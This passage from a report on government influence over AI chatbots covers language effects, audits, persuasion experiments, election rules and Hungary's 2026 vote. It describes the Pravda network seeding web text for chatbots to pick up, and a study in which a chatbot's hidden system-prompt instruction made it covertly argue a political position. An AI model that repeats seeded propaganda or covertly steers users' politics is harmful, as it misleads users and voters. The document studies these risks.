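| 900,000 | 5% | 5.1% |

The same act of censorship greatly changes the balance in the first language and hardly affects the second.

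To test the role of language on a subject that involves no propaganda, the researchers asked three models, in 56 languages, when children should receive particular vaccine doses. They compared the answers with the official schedules of 59 countries. For doses where the national schedule differs from the American one, they estimate that GPT-4o gives the national answer 8% of the time when 60% of a language's speakers live in the country, and 17% of the time when 98% do. Institutions thus seem to have more influence on a model's answers when few people in other countries use their language.

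In the same test, the models most often gave the American schedule, whatever the language of the question, which shows that information crosses between languages. Foreign text may therefore dilute a government's message on subjects that the world's press covers, such as a war or a disputed national election. A government probably has more influence over answers about subjects that only domestic media discuss, such as a regional hospital or a provincial governor.

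Nobody has yet shown that slant increases steadily as languages get smaller. Chinese is one of the world's largest languages, yet its slant is strong. The 37-country comparison also left out languages that GPT-4o translated poorly, so it may have missed some of the most exposed countries. Speakers of those languages are also at a disadvantage because fewer researchers can check the models' answers.

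### Deliberate seeding and the Pravda network

A government could also publish text for AI systems to collect. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, which led researchers to suspect that they were meant for search engines and AI systems. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year.

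NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Some of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a user trying to produce disinformation, so that figure does not measure how often an ordinary user would receive a false answer.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less influence when they asked four chatbots 13 questions related to claims from the Pravda network. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly while warning that the claims were disputed. These references appeared mainly where reliable sources had published little on the subject. The study covers few questions, but its results suggest that the network benefits more from gaps in coverage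 than from its enormous output.

The two tests measure different things, and neither can show that the network changed what models learned in training. When a chatbot cites a page, it has usually found that page through web retrieval. Seeding through retrieval is faster than seeding through training data, because the text does not have to wait for a new model, but it is also easier to reverse. A company can block known sites from its search results in a day, whereas it may have to retrain a model to remove what the model has learned.

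The network's article count probably overstates its effect on training. The makers of training sets such as CulturaX remove duplicate pages, so thousands of identical articles add little. The Chinese material was harder to remove because other websites had mixed official passages into their own pages. This mixing required years of government influence over what newspapers, companies and officials wrote, which a foreign propaganda network would struggle to reproduce.

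The Pravda network's limited success is therefore weak evidence of what an incumbent could achieve at home. Russia is trying to influence answers in languages such as English and French, where independent journalism is plentiful. A government writing in its own country's language may face little competition, and it can suppress reports and publish its own in their place. If a ministry published hundreds of free pages about a procurement scandal that domestic newspapers were afraid to investigate, a chatbot searching in that language might find nothing else.

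The researchers write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, but they expect governments to try as more people use chatbots. Intent will be hard to prove, because governments have always published favourable material. A large volume of propaganda alone would be weaker evidence of an attempt to influence models than pages that attract almost no readers, repeat official wording and are unusually easy for crawlers to collect.

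## Experiments on whether slanted answers change opinions

Waight and colleagues found that chatbots answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English, but they did not test whether reading such answers improves people's opinion of the Chinese government. Persuasion experiments can test this, and the effects they find range from very large to almost none. The size of the effect depends a lot on whether participants set out to discuss politics or encountered it while doing something else.

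### Conversations designed to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. In the average condition, the conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

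Some participants in the study only read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o. This is closer to everyday use, since people often read a chatbot's answer without arguing with it. Conversation was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than the message, which implies that the message alone moved readers by about 7 points.

The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point, so this advantage of chatbots over broadcasters may be small. About 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy fell when the models were instructed to use facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with those instructions, compared with 78% with others.

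When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. This suggests that a government could get most of the persuasive benefit from true statements chosen to suit it, which fact-checkers would struggle to fault.

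People's views of candidates are harder to change than their views of policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and that the effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas a government would slant an assistant without telling its users.

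AI is also more persuasive than the people campaigns now employ. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants held text conversations with AI models, professional canvassers or elite debaters, including four world champions. The models moved opinion by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3 and the canvassers by 6.9. Coaching the debaters did not close the gap, but limiting the AI to human typing speed and message length did, because the AI then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate.

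When the researchers contacted the participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A government that persuaded people in the spring would therefore have little of that effect left by an autumn election unless it kept talking to them.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A government that runs an assistant would more likely hide its argument in answers about other topics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well this works in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups.

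For 1,422 people, the chatbot's system prompt included a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. The model was to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, when the conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else used the chatbot without the instruction, and at the end 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

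| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical number of words naming the policy | 54 per conversation that raised it | 212 |

The 21 points look more dramatic than the average change of opinion, about half a point on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues counted supporters as voting yes and everyone else as voting no, so a small move from "neutral" to "support" changed a no vote to a yes.

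The covert version had so little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the argument.

The argument's rarity only partly explains the small effect. Among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats suggested more openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive remarks as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. A sentence or two in passing seems to persuade people only weakly, even when the chatbot repeats it often.

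Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A ministry whose assistant is the easiest way to claim a benefit would have less reason to worry about this than a company with competitors would.

A smaller test in the same project more closely resembles a voter asking a question and getting a slanted reply. During the four weeks before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the covert effect and about half the effect of the open conversation. Three weeks later, the difference was still 0.101. The test measures the effect of slant once someone asks about a topic, but not how often people would ask, because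 the participants did not choose the topic.

Few Americans have firm views on basic income, the issue tested, so Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues. But they gave the model a restrained instruction and did not train it to persuade. A government that controlled post-training could go further, though it would run a greater risk of discovery.

### Answers that leave things out

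Most persuasion experiments test arguments, but censorship usually works by leaving information out. The closest evidence on censorship comes from studies of answers that only select or emphasise information. In a Yale experiment, ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had told the chatbots to persuade (announced in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias*, 2026). *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this happened even when the facts were accurate and the question was neutral.

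Slanted summaries in search results can also influence people's attitudes. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) compared summaries that stressed benefits with summaries that stressed harms among about 2,000 people. Nearly a fifth of them misreported whether they had seen an AI summary. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) gave Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral model without telling them which, and found that bias could influence their choices. The topics were deliberately obscure because people with little prior knowledge are the most likely to need an answer.

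No experiment seems to have directly tested the effect of refusals yet. Such a test would need to have participants ask about a real scandal and randomly assign them to receive a full answer, an answer without the damaging part, or a refusal. Participants should then be free to search elsewhere, because the main difference between omission and refusal may be that a refusal prompts people to look.

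Until someone runs this experiment, the effect can be roughly estimated. Suppose the full answer would lower support for the government by 7 points among people who did not know about the scandal. An answer that omits the scandal prevents that whole loss. A refusal prevents only 4.9 points of it if 30% of users then go to another source that tells them the same thing. Neither prevents any loss among people who already knew. The most a government can gain from silence therefore depends on how damaging the hidden fact is and how many people have yet to hear it.

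### What happens when users are warned

Several experiments warn people before they talk to a persuasive model, to test whether slant still works when people know about it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that even a short general warning gives some protection. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some American participants that the model might lean progressive or conservative, choosing the wording based on each participant's party. The warning made the model less persuasive.

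How well a warning works depends on what it discloses. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of participants who saw no label already knew they were talking to an AI, so labeling it as one added almost no information. Disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect, although about a fifth of those who saw this disclosure could not correctly recall it afterwards. Knowing a model's nationality seems to offer no such protection. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found no difference in persuasiveness between models presented as Chinese and those presented as American.

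Hidden slant is thus somewhat less persuasive when users know about it, which is one reason to call it entrenchment. But people saw these warnings moments before they read the answers. A newspaper report that a ministry had slanted its assistant would reach fewer users, and many of those who saw it would have forgotten it by the time they asked a question.

### How many people ask about elections

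Pew Research found that 8% of US adults have used AI for election information, while the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center found that 40% have. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, cites both figures and attributes the gap to how pollsters word the question. Someone who checked where to vete or asked how tariffs affect prices might count as a user in one survey but not in another. AI summaries at the top of search results make users even harder to count, since 65% of Americans report seeing them at least sometimes.

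Other surveys fall in between. In May 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 people which sources they would probably use to learn about candidates, and 15% named a chatbot, compared with 68% for news articles (caucusai, 2026, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*). A survey by the UK AI Security Institute found that 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot in the week before the 2024 election to get information directly relevant to their electoral choice (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025). The same study found that people who researched political issues with AI learned as much as those who searched the web, so a chatbot that gives honest answers can help inform voters.

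Elections appear to be a much rarer topic in records of actual use. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own platform, 0.74% of conversations touched on the midterms.

These figures are compatible with the surveys because they count conversations, while the surveys count people. If someone has 100 conversations during a campaign and each has a 0.51% chance of being about the election, the chance that at least one is about the election is 40%. The true share of people who have such a conversation is probably lower, since people interested in politics will account for many of them.

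### ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms

The Princeton researchers also examined what ChatGPT told its users. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each person's own account questions about candidates, the administration, voting advice and local election news. It sent every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans).

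In the preliminary results, switching memory on changed the slant by only about 0.1 points on that scale, after allowing for ordinary variation between answers. On average, the answers moved towards the user's own party. ChatGPT explicitly recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for advice, both with memory on. In one, it recommended that a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy vote for the Democratic candidate.

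A slant towards each user's own side does little to help an incumbent, because it pleases the opposition's supporters too. However, the audit measured only the slant that memory adds. It would miss any bias towards one party that was equally strong with memory on and off, so the tiny figure is not evidence that ChatGPT's answers were neutral.

### From policy opinions to votes

A chatbot may persuade voters that the government is right about pensions, but they may still vote against it over hospitals. Election choices depend on many issues and on party loyalty, which probably explains why models moved British policy views by 9 points or more but support for American presidential candidates by only 2 or 3. Vargiu and Nai also describe an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, in which the effects reached double digits. An incumbent could therefore gain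 more from a slanted assistant in a referendum than in a general election, particularly if the referendum would extend the incumbent's powers.

Even if an answer changes how much someone supports a candidate, it may not change their vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 23 on a 100-point scale of support will still vote for the other side, and only people near the middle are likely to switch.

AI can change what people do as well as what they think. In the charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus, and an AI fundraiser raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. But participants decided straight after the conversation, while voters usually have days or weeks to hear from the other side. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how participants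 responded to a new request.

If every party can use equally persuasive AI, much of the effect may cancel out. The incumbent gains an advantage when it can influence which positions the models will argue for. For example, the Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested helped the government's supporters more readily than its critics.

### A rough estimate

Slanted answers change the government's share of the vote by the product of four numbers: the share of voters who ask an AI system, the share of those who receive slanted answers, the average change in support for the government among those who receive them, and the fraction of that change that remains on polling day.

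| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who ask a chatbot about the election | 8% | 40% |
| Share of them who receive a slanted answer | 5% | 50% |
| Immediate gain for the government among those people | 2 points | 10 points |
| Share of the effect left on polling day | 14% | 100% |
| Change in the government's vote share | 0.001 points | 2 points |

In a country with 10 million voters, the government would gain about 110 votes in the low case and 200,000 in the high one. If all of those votes came from its main rival, its lead over that rival would grow by twice as many.

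The shares of people who ask are the two American survey figures. The shares who receive slanted answers are assumptions. 5% might describe a country with one compliant chatbot among many, and 50% a country where the government influences most of them. The low figure for the gain comes from the covert experiment, where the average shift was 1 point but only about half the group received the argument. The high figure is typical of open persuasion on policy. The low figure for persistence is 14% because about that much of the AI's effect remained after ten months, and the high figure of 100% assumes that everybody asks on the eve of the vote.

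The high case is therefore an extreme. If people asked a month earlier and 40% of the effect survived, the gain would fall from 2 points to 0.8. If the initial effect were also 3 points, as for presidential candidates, instead of 10, the gain would be about 0.24 points.

The immediate gain is the least known of the four terms, although its range in the table is not the widest. Surveys can establish who asks, audits can measure how many answers are slanted, and follow-up interviews can track how changes in opinion fade. But none of the experiments in this section measured how slanted answers to voters' own questions changed a real vote, so both figures for the gain come from studies of other effects.

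Multiplying averages also assumes that the people who ask are as easy to persuade as everyone else. Velez and colleagues expect them to be more politically engaged and harder to persuade, which would make the estimate too high in both cases. The estimate also leaves out people who never ask but hear an answer from a friend or read text a chatbot helped write, which would make it too low in both cases.

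### Where other sources are blocked

Most of these experiments took place in the United States and Britain, and the remaining studies about political candidates took place in Canada and Poland. Participants there could hear the government's critics every day. Many already knew the facts a slanted answer would leave out, and they soon met other views after the chat. That may be one reason the effects faded.

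Slanted answers could have a larger and longer-lasting effect in a country where the government blocks other sources, because fewer people know the missing facts and people later see less that contradicts the official account. Chen and Yang found a lasting change in beliefs among students in Beijing, and NTV affected Russian votes in 1999. Both findings suggest that information can matter a great deal to people who have lacked it.

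Yet a slanted chatbot may add little to what citizens of such a country already hear from television, school and newspapers. An experiment there that compared it with no chatbot might find almost no effect, even if an honest chatbot would have changed many minds. To measure the full effect of the slant, an experiment would need to compare the slanted chatbot with the honest one that people would otherwise have used. Some users would still sense the bias, as they did in the American experiment, but they would have no better chatbot to switch to.

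## Election-period rules for platforms and chatbots

The effect of AI persuasion fades within months, so a fake video or a slanted answer probably does the most damage in the last days before a vote. Several countries have rules for this period, most of which cover what platforms must remove. Brazil also restricts what chatbots may tell voters.

Suppose a video appears two days before polling day in which a challenger seems to accept a bribe. If the video is fake, a rule that takes it offline within hours protects voters. But if a genuine video shows a minister accepting a bribe, an official could use the same rule to call it fake and keep it offline until the polls close. Four questions help to judge whether a rule is more likely to protect the election or the government:

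- Who decides what platforms must remove?
- How fast must they remove it?
- Does the rule cover the government's own messages?
- Can people appeal in time to get a lawful post back before the vote?

The first question matters more when the deadline is short, because a platform with three hours to obey can hardly check whether an order is justified.

### Brazil's rules on AI content

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organises elections, writes detailed rules for them and judges disputes. Its *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) updates the campaign rules for the October 2026 general election. The electoral courts and the platforms decide whether to remove content, not the president or a ministry. The judge who drafted the resolution, Kassio Nunes Marques, was also unlikely to favour President Lula, because former president Jair Bolsonaro had appointed him to the Supreme Court and Bolsonaro's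 son Flávio was Lula's leading challenger.

In the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026), a justice explains that the court can adjust its technology rules faster than the legislature could. The drawback is that the court also judges disputes about the rules it wrote.

Campaigns may use AI-generated images and audio if they label them. But from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish new AI content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or other public figure, even with a label. Platforms must remove violations immediately, even without a court order. They must also act without an order against certain other content, including unproven claims that discredit the voting machines.

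When a platform removes such claims, it has to give its reasons and offer an appeal. The user can also ask a court to restore the post, but has to show that it was lawful. In disputes about AI content, a judge may require the person responsible to prove how they produced it and that it is true. A large campaign can keep the records needed for this more easily than a volunteer who makes videos at home.

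Brazil's election law bars most government advertising in the three months before a vote. The rules are less balanced before then. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026) reports that the electoral court kept a ban on individuals paying to promote criticism of the public administration before the official campaign. In May of an election year, therefore, a ministry could advertise its achievements, within spending limits, while a citizen could criticise them online but not pay to reach more people.

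### Brazil's ban on voting advice from chatbots

Under the resolution, AI providers may not rank, recommend or prioritise candidates or parties, even if a user asks them to. They also may not favour or disfavour anyone, directly or indirectly. The second ban is very broad. If one candidate cut crime as governor and another did not, a truthful answer about their records could count as favouring the first.

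The Brazilian research institute ITS Rio put about a dozen election questions to each of seven chatbots in March 2026, before the rules took effect, and a slightly revised set in May. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) gives the share of answers that ranked candidates:

| Chatbot | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
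| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

Ranking became more common after the ban, but Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. The average for the other chatbots fell from 77% to 74%. Meta had replaced the model behind Meta AI in April, which may be why the chatbot stopped blocking election questions. The other changes are also hard to interpret, because a single answer changes a chatbot's score by eight or nine percentage points.

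No court had yet settled what counts as ranking, so ITS Rio counted every kind. By this standard, even a chatbot that declines to name the best candidate breaks the rule if it lists the candidates in order of their poll results. Some answers went further. When asked about crime, Grok advised users to consider Ronaldo Caiado as the candidate with the best proven record of reducing violence in a state.

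The ban therefore had little visible effect in its first two months. It carries no specific penalty, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). But under the MPF's *Acordo de Cooperação* (2026), federal prosecutors agreed to receive ITS Rio's audits and contact companies about violations.

Companies also had to file compliance plans with the court. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) relies on several general safeguards, such as training ChatGPT not to take political sides, rather than a single filter built for elections. X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) covers Grok, but X Brasil, a subsidiary, says it cannot technically or legally change how Grok works. A court order to X Brasil could therefore change Grok's answers only if the developer cooperated.

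### South Korea's ban on campaign deepfakes

South Korean law bans realistic deepfakes in campaigning during the 90 days before an election, even if they are labeled. The National Election Commission, which is independent of the government, asks platforms to delete them. The commission allows deepfakes that encourage voting without supporting or opposing anyone, according to International IDEA's *Korea, Republic of*.

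Digital Today reports that the commission made 10,510 requests to delete deepfake posts during the 2025 presidential election, and 10,319 for the local elections by 27 May 2026, a week before the vote. *Deepfakes, real votes* reports that when requests for the local elections had reached 8,832, the authorities had filed only two criminal complaints, requested one investigation and issued 32 warnings.

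Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* reports that the commission found 251,379 illegal posts of all kinds in four elections from 2022 to 2025. About 4% were deepfakes and 70% broke the rules on publishing opinion polls. South Korean platforms took an average of 3.5 days to delete a post and foreign ones 13.6 days, while 11,105 posts never came down. At that pace, a fake that the commission finds on a foreign platform in the last week will often stay online past polling day. Slow removal makes the rule less useful both for stopping fakes and for hiding genuine news.

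These figures do not show which parties' supporters had written the posts. There is some weak evidence that enforcement was not one-sided:

- In 2025 the commission reported three people over deepfakes about both main presidential candidates, including images of candidates in prison uniform (Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*).
- The legislator who obtained the figures, Jung Hee-yong, belongs to the opposition People Power Party and wants platforms to delete more. He would hardly ask for this if he thought the commission was targeting his party.

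The government has a larger role in detecting and punishing deepfakes than in requesting their deletion. *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026) reports that the interior ministry helped build the deepfake detection model. In April 2026, Prime Minister Kim Min-seok promised to punish AI-generated fake news as severely as the law allows (Asia Business Daily, 2026). By late May, police had caught 921 people suspected of spreading false and defamatory campaign claims, whether or not they used AI.

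Election rules also require officials to stay neutral and ban them from campaigning, as the National Election Commission's guide for officials explains. In the race for governor of Gyeongnam province, police investigated claims that a candidate's campaign had made deepfakes to defame an opponent, and suspected that public officials were involved (OECD's *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation* (2026)).

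People can challenge a deletion request in court, but the ruling can come too late to help before the vote. The Supreme Court of Korea's *2023두39601 정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025) concerns three posts on a women's online forum. Two days before the parliamentary election of April 2020, a local election commission asked the forum's operator to delete them under a rule against insulting people's sex or region in campaigns. One post urged readers to vote for right-wing parties instead of the left, which held the presidency at the time. In December 2025, more than five and a half years after the vote, the Supreme Court ruled that none of the posts had broken the rule. An appeal over a deepfake could be just as slow, though this case did not involve one.

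### India's three-hour deadline

In February 2026, India's IT ministry cut the time platforms have to obey a removal order from 36 hours to three (Onmanorama's *India tightens rules on AI content, orders 3-hour takedown of flagged posts* (2026)). The order can come from a court or the government. The deadline covers all kinds of unlawful content, and the rules also require labels on AI-generated material (Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026)). The rules apply all year, including during election campaigns.

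This combination is much riskier than Brazil's because officials who answer to the government can give the orders. SabrangIndia (2026) points out that the rules tie compliance more closely to "safe harbour", which protects platforms from liability for what users post. A platform could lose this protection by defending a lawful post, but it risks almost nothing by deleting it. The labelling duty covers a ministry's AI videos as well as the opposition's, but officials are unlikely to order the removal of their own government's posts.

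Platforms can challenge removal orders in court, but they have to comply in the meantime. X challenged the government's system for sending these orders, and the Karnataka High Court dismissed the case in September 2025. Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) says the shorter deadline may lead to further legal challenges.

India's Election Commission can order removals too. In April 2024, a month after the IT ministry dropped its permission rule for AI models, the commission ordered X to take down four political posts. Two came from parties outside the governing alliance, one from the leader of an allied party, and one from a politician in the governing BJP. X complied but said it disagreed, and it published the orders. This let the public see that the commission had acted against both sides, though four posts are too few to show a pattern.

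### Singapore and an allegation of partisan use

Singapore's 2024 law bans realistic AI-generated or manipulated content that shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not. It applies from when an election is formally called until the polls close, and it covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones. The Returning Officer, a civil servant in charge of the election, can order people and platforms to remove such content. Platforms that refuse face fines of up to S$1 million.

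The ban is narrow and does not cover opinions or genuine recordings. It applies to the governing party too, and any candidate can ask for a fake to be removed. However, the Elections Department is part of the Prime Minister's Office. An official campaign also lasts only about nine days, so even if a court were willing to review an order, its ruling would probably come after the vote.

A more serious dispute arose over an older Singaporean law, which since 2019 has let ministers order corrections to online statements they consider false. The first four orders went to two opposition politicians, an opposition party and the editor of a website critical of the government. Critics accused the government of using the law against its opponents before an election. In January 2020 the communications minister, S. Iswaran, told parliament that the pattern was a coincidence.

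The early cases do not prove he was wrong. Opposition politicians make more critical claims about the government than anyone else, so even a fair official would probably correct them more often. The stronger objection is that the law gives ministers this power but gives the opposition no equivalent when a minister makes a false claim. During election campaigns, senior civil servants use the power instead of ministers, which reduces the problem but leaves the decision within the government.

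The opposition Singapore Democratic Party challenged the orders it had received in court. The Court of Appeal set aside part of them in October 2021, 15 months after the general election.

### The European Union's rules on political advertising

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. It covers advertisements rather than ordinary posts, so it does not govern an unpaid chatbot answer. Each advertisement must show who paid for it, how much they paid and which election it concerns. Advertisers need people's explicit consent to use their personal data for targeting, and sponsors from outside the EU may not advertise in the three months before a vote. In the month before the vote, publishers have 48 hours to deal with complaints about an advertisement.

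Enforcement falls to national authorities, whose independence varies from country to country. The regulation also exempts official government information unless it is designed to influence a vote or other political decision. This could favour incumbents, because a government might present a leaflet about its new pension scheme as information, while an opposition leaflet attacking the scheme would plainly be political.

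Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU rather than comply with the regulation, which does not ban such ads. The halt was in effect during Hungary's 2026 election. The companies' decisions limited campaigns more than any removal order under the regulation could have.

### What chatbot makers restrict on their own

Two of the largest chatbot makers have different rules on campaigning. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans political advertisements and the use of its products for large-scale campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may still use ChatGPT for work such as planning, translation and internal briefings. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) prohibits deceptive campaigns and false information about voting, but counts creating campaign content as a legitimate use.

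Anthropic tested its rules with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests, and two of its models responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time. This suggests that the models can tell the two kinds apart in examples Anthropic chose, but it does not show how they would handle a disputed case, such as a harsh but accurate attack on a minister.

Limits on campaign messages can affect an incumbent less than a challenger, even if the company enforces them fairly. A ministry already has press officers, and a letter about new hospitals need not mention a candidate. A new party with few staff would gain more from a tool that writes thousands of messages. OpenAI's advertising policy treats the two more evenly. According to the company's Brazilian compliance plan, the ban also covers advertisements about government actions such as taxes and immigration enforcement, so a ministry could not buy the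 space that parties are denied.

The plan also gives an example of a request ChatGPT should not help with: how to turn Indian voters against their current government. The underlying rule covers manipulation of political opinions in general, so it should also protect the opposition. However, a challenger usually has to change more minds than a popular incumbent.

Users have little control over these decisions. Companies can change their rules during a campaign, and a government can pressure them privately. X Brasil's plan lists politically motivated government requests among 12 risks to the election but rates the remaining risk as negligible. That is the company's own assessment, so it is weak evidence that X would resist such a request.

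### Does silence favour incumbents?

A rule that makes chatbots avoid politics treats every party alike, but it may still help the party in power because voters already know more about it. Suppose 90% of voters know what the incumbent stands for and only 50% know what the challenger stands for. If a random 10% of voters asked a chatbot and learned about both, those figures would rise to 91% and 55%. The rule would therefore deprive the challenger of a five-point gain and the incumbent of only a one-point gain. The effect on votes could be smaller or even go the other way, since some voters will dislike what they learn.

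Older evidence partly supports this argument. In the 1970s, the political scientist Gary Jacobson found that campaign spending won more votes for challengers than for incumbents in elections to the US Congress, probably because voters had more to learn about the challengers. But incumbents also spend more when they expect a close race, which can make their spending look less effective than it is. Russia's government party won fewer votes where people could watch NTV, which also fits the argument, but that channel backed the opposition.

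Limits on campaigning can also hurt incumbents. Brazil capped spending in mayoral races in 2016, and Eric Avis and colleagues found that stricter caps attracted more candidates and made sitting mayors less likely to win re-election. Unlike a cap, which reduces the advantage of the better-funded candidate, a chatbot that won't discuss the election removes a source of information that costs campaigns nothing.

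ITS Rio's audit, the closest evidence on chatbots, suggests that the least-known candidates would lose little if chatbots declined to discuss candidates. The chatbots' answers concentrated on the front-runners, so few of the chatbots mentioned presidential candidates with low poll numbers, such as Samara Martins and Hertz Dias. DeepSeek sometimes declined to recommend anyone and sent users to the electoral court's website instead. Once candidates have registered, the court's list includes all of them, so such a refusal could help a minor candidate more than an answer based on polls would.

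When chatbots refuse to answer election questions, a moderately well-known challenger has more to lose than a famous or obscure one. A chatbot that answered might mention this challenger, and many voters would still have something to learn about them. Nobody knows whether refusals reduce these candidates' votes, because no experiments have tested this.

The harm done by a chatbot's silence also depends on what it refuses to do. A chatbot can decline to choose between two candidates and still explain what each proposes. Refusing to explain their proposals does much more harm to the lesser-known candidate. Under OpenAI's guidelines for ChatGPT, refusing to discuss a subject because it is politically sensitive counts as steering users. Brazil's ban mainly targets recommendations, but the words "directly or indirectly" might lead a cautious company to stop its chatbot from discussing candidates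 at all.

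## Hungary's 2026 election

Google and Meta officially stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU about six months before Hungary voted on 12 April 2026, although some still got through. The halt hurt Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, more than its rivals, because it had been by far the biggest buyer. But Fidesz still had a captured media system behind it and campaigned heavily with AI-generated videos. It lost badly after 16 years in power. This is the best-documented defeat of an elected incumbent with both advantages.

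### An unequal contest

By 2026, pro-government outlets made up more than 80% of Hungary's traditional media, according to the *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) by Hungarian civil society groups that monitor elections. State advertising helped build this system, as Szeidl and Szucs showed. The International Election Observation Mission's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) reports that candidates could campaign freely but that "there was no level playing field". Orbán wrote to voters on official letterhead, repeating Fidesz's messages about the war in Ukraine. The state energy company put up billboards about energy security, another Fidesz theme. The government also sent political messages to people who had given their contact details for public programmes.

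The challenger was Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider who broke with the government in early 2024. His party, TISZA, won 30% of the vote in that year's European election, and several opposition parties later stayed off the national ballot to avoid splitting the vote against Orbán. Political Capital, a research institute in Budapest, gives the result:

| Party | Share of domestic list vote | Seats out of 199 |
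|---|---|---|
| TISZA | 55.8% | 141 |
| Fidesz and its ally KDNP | 36.3% | 52 |
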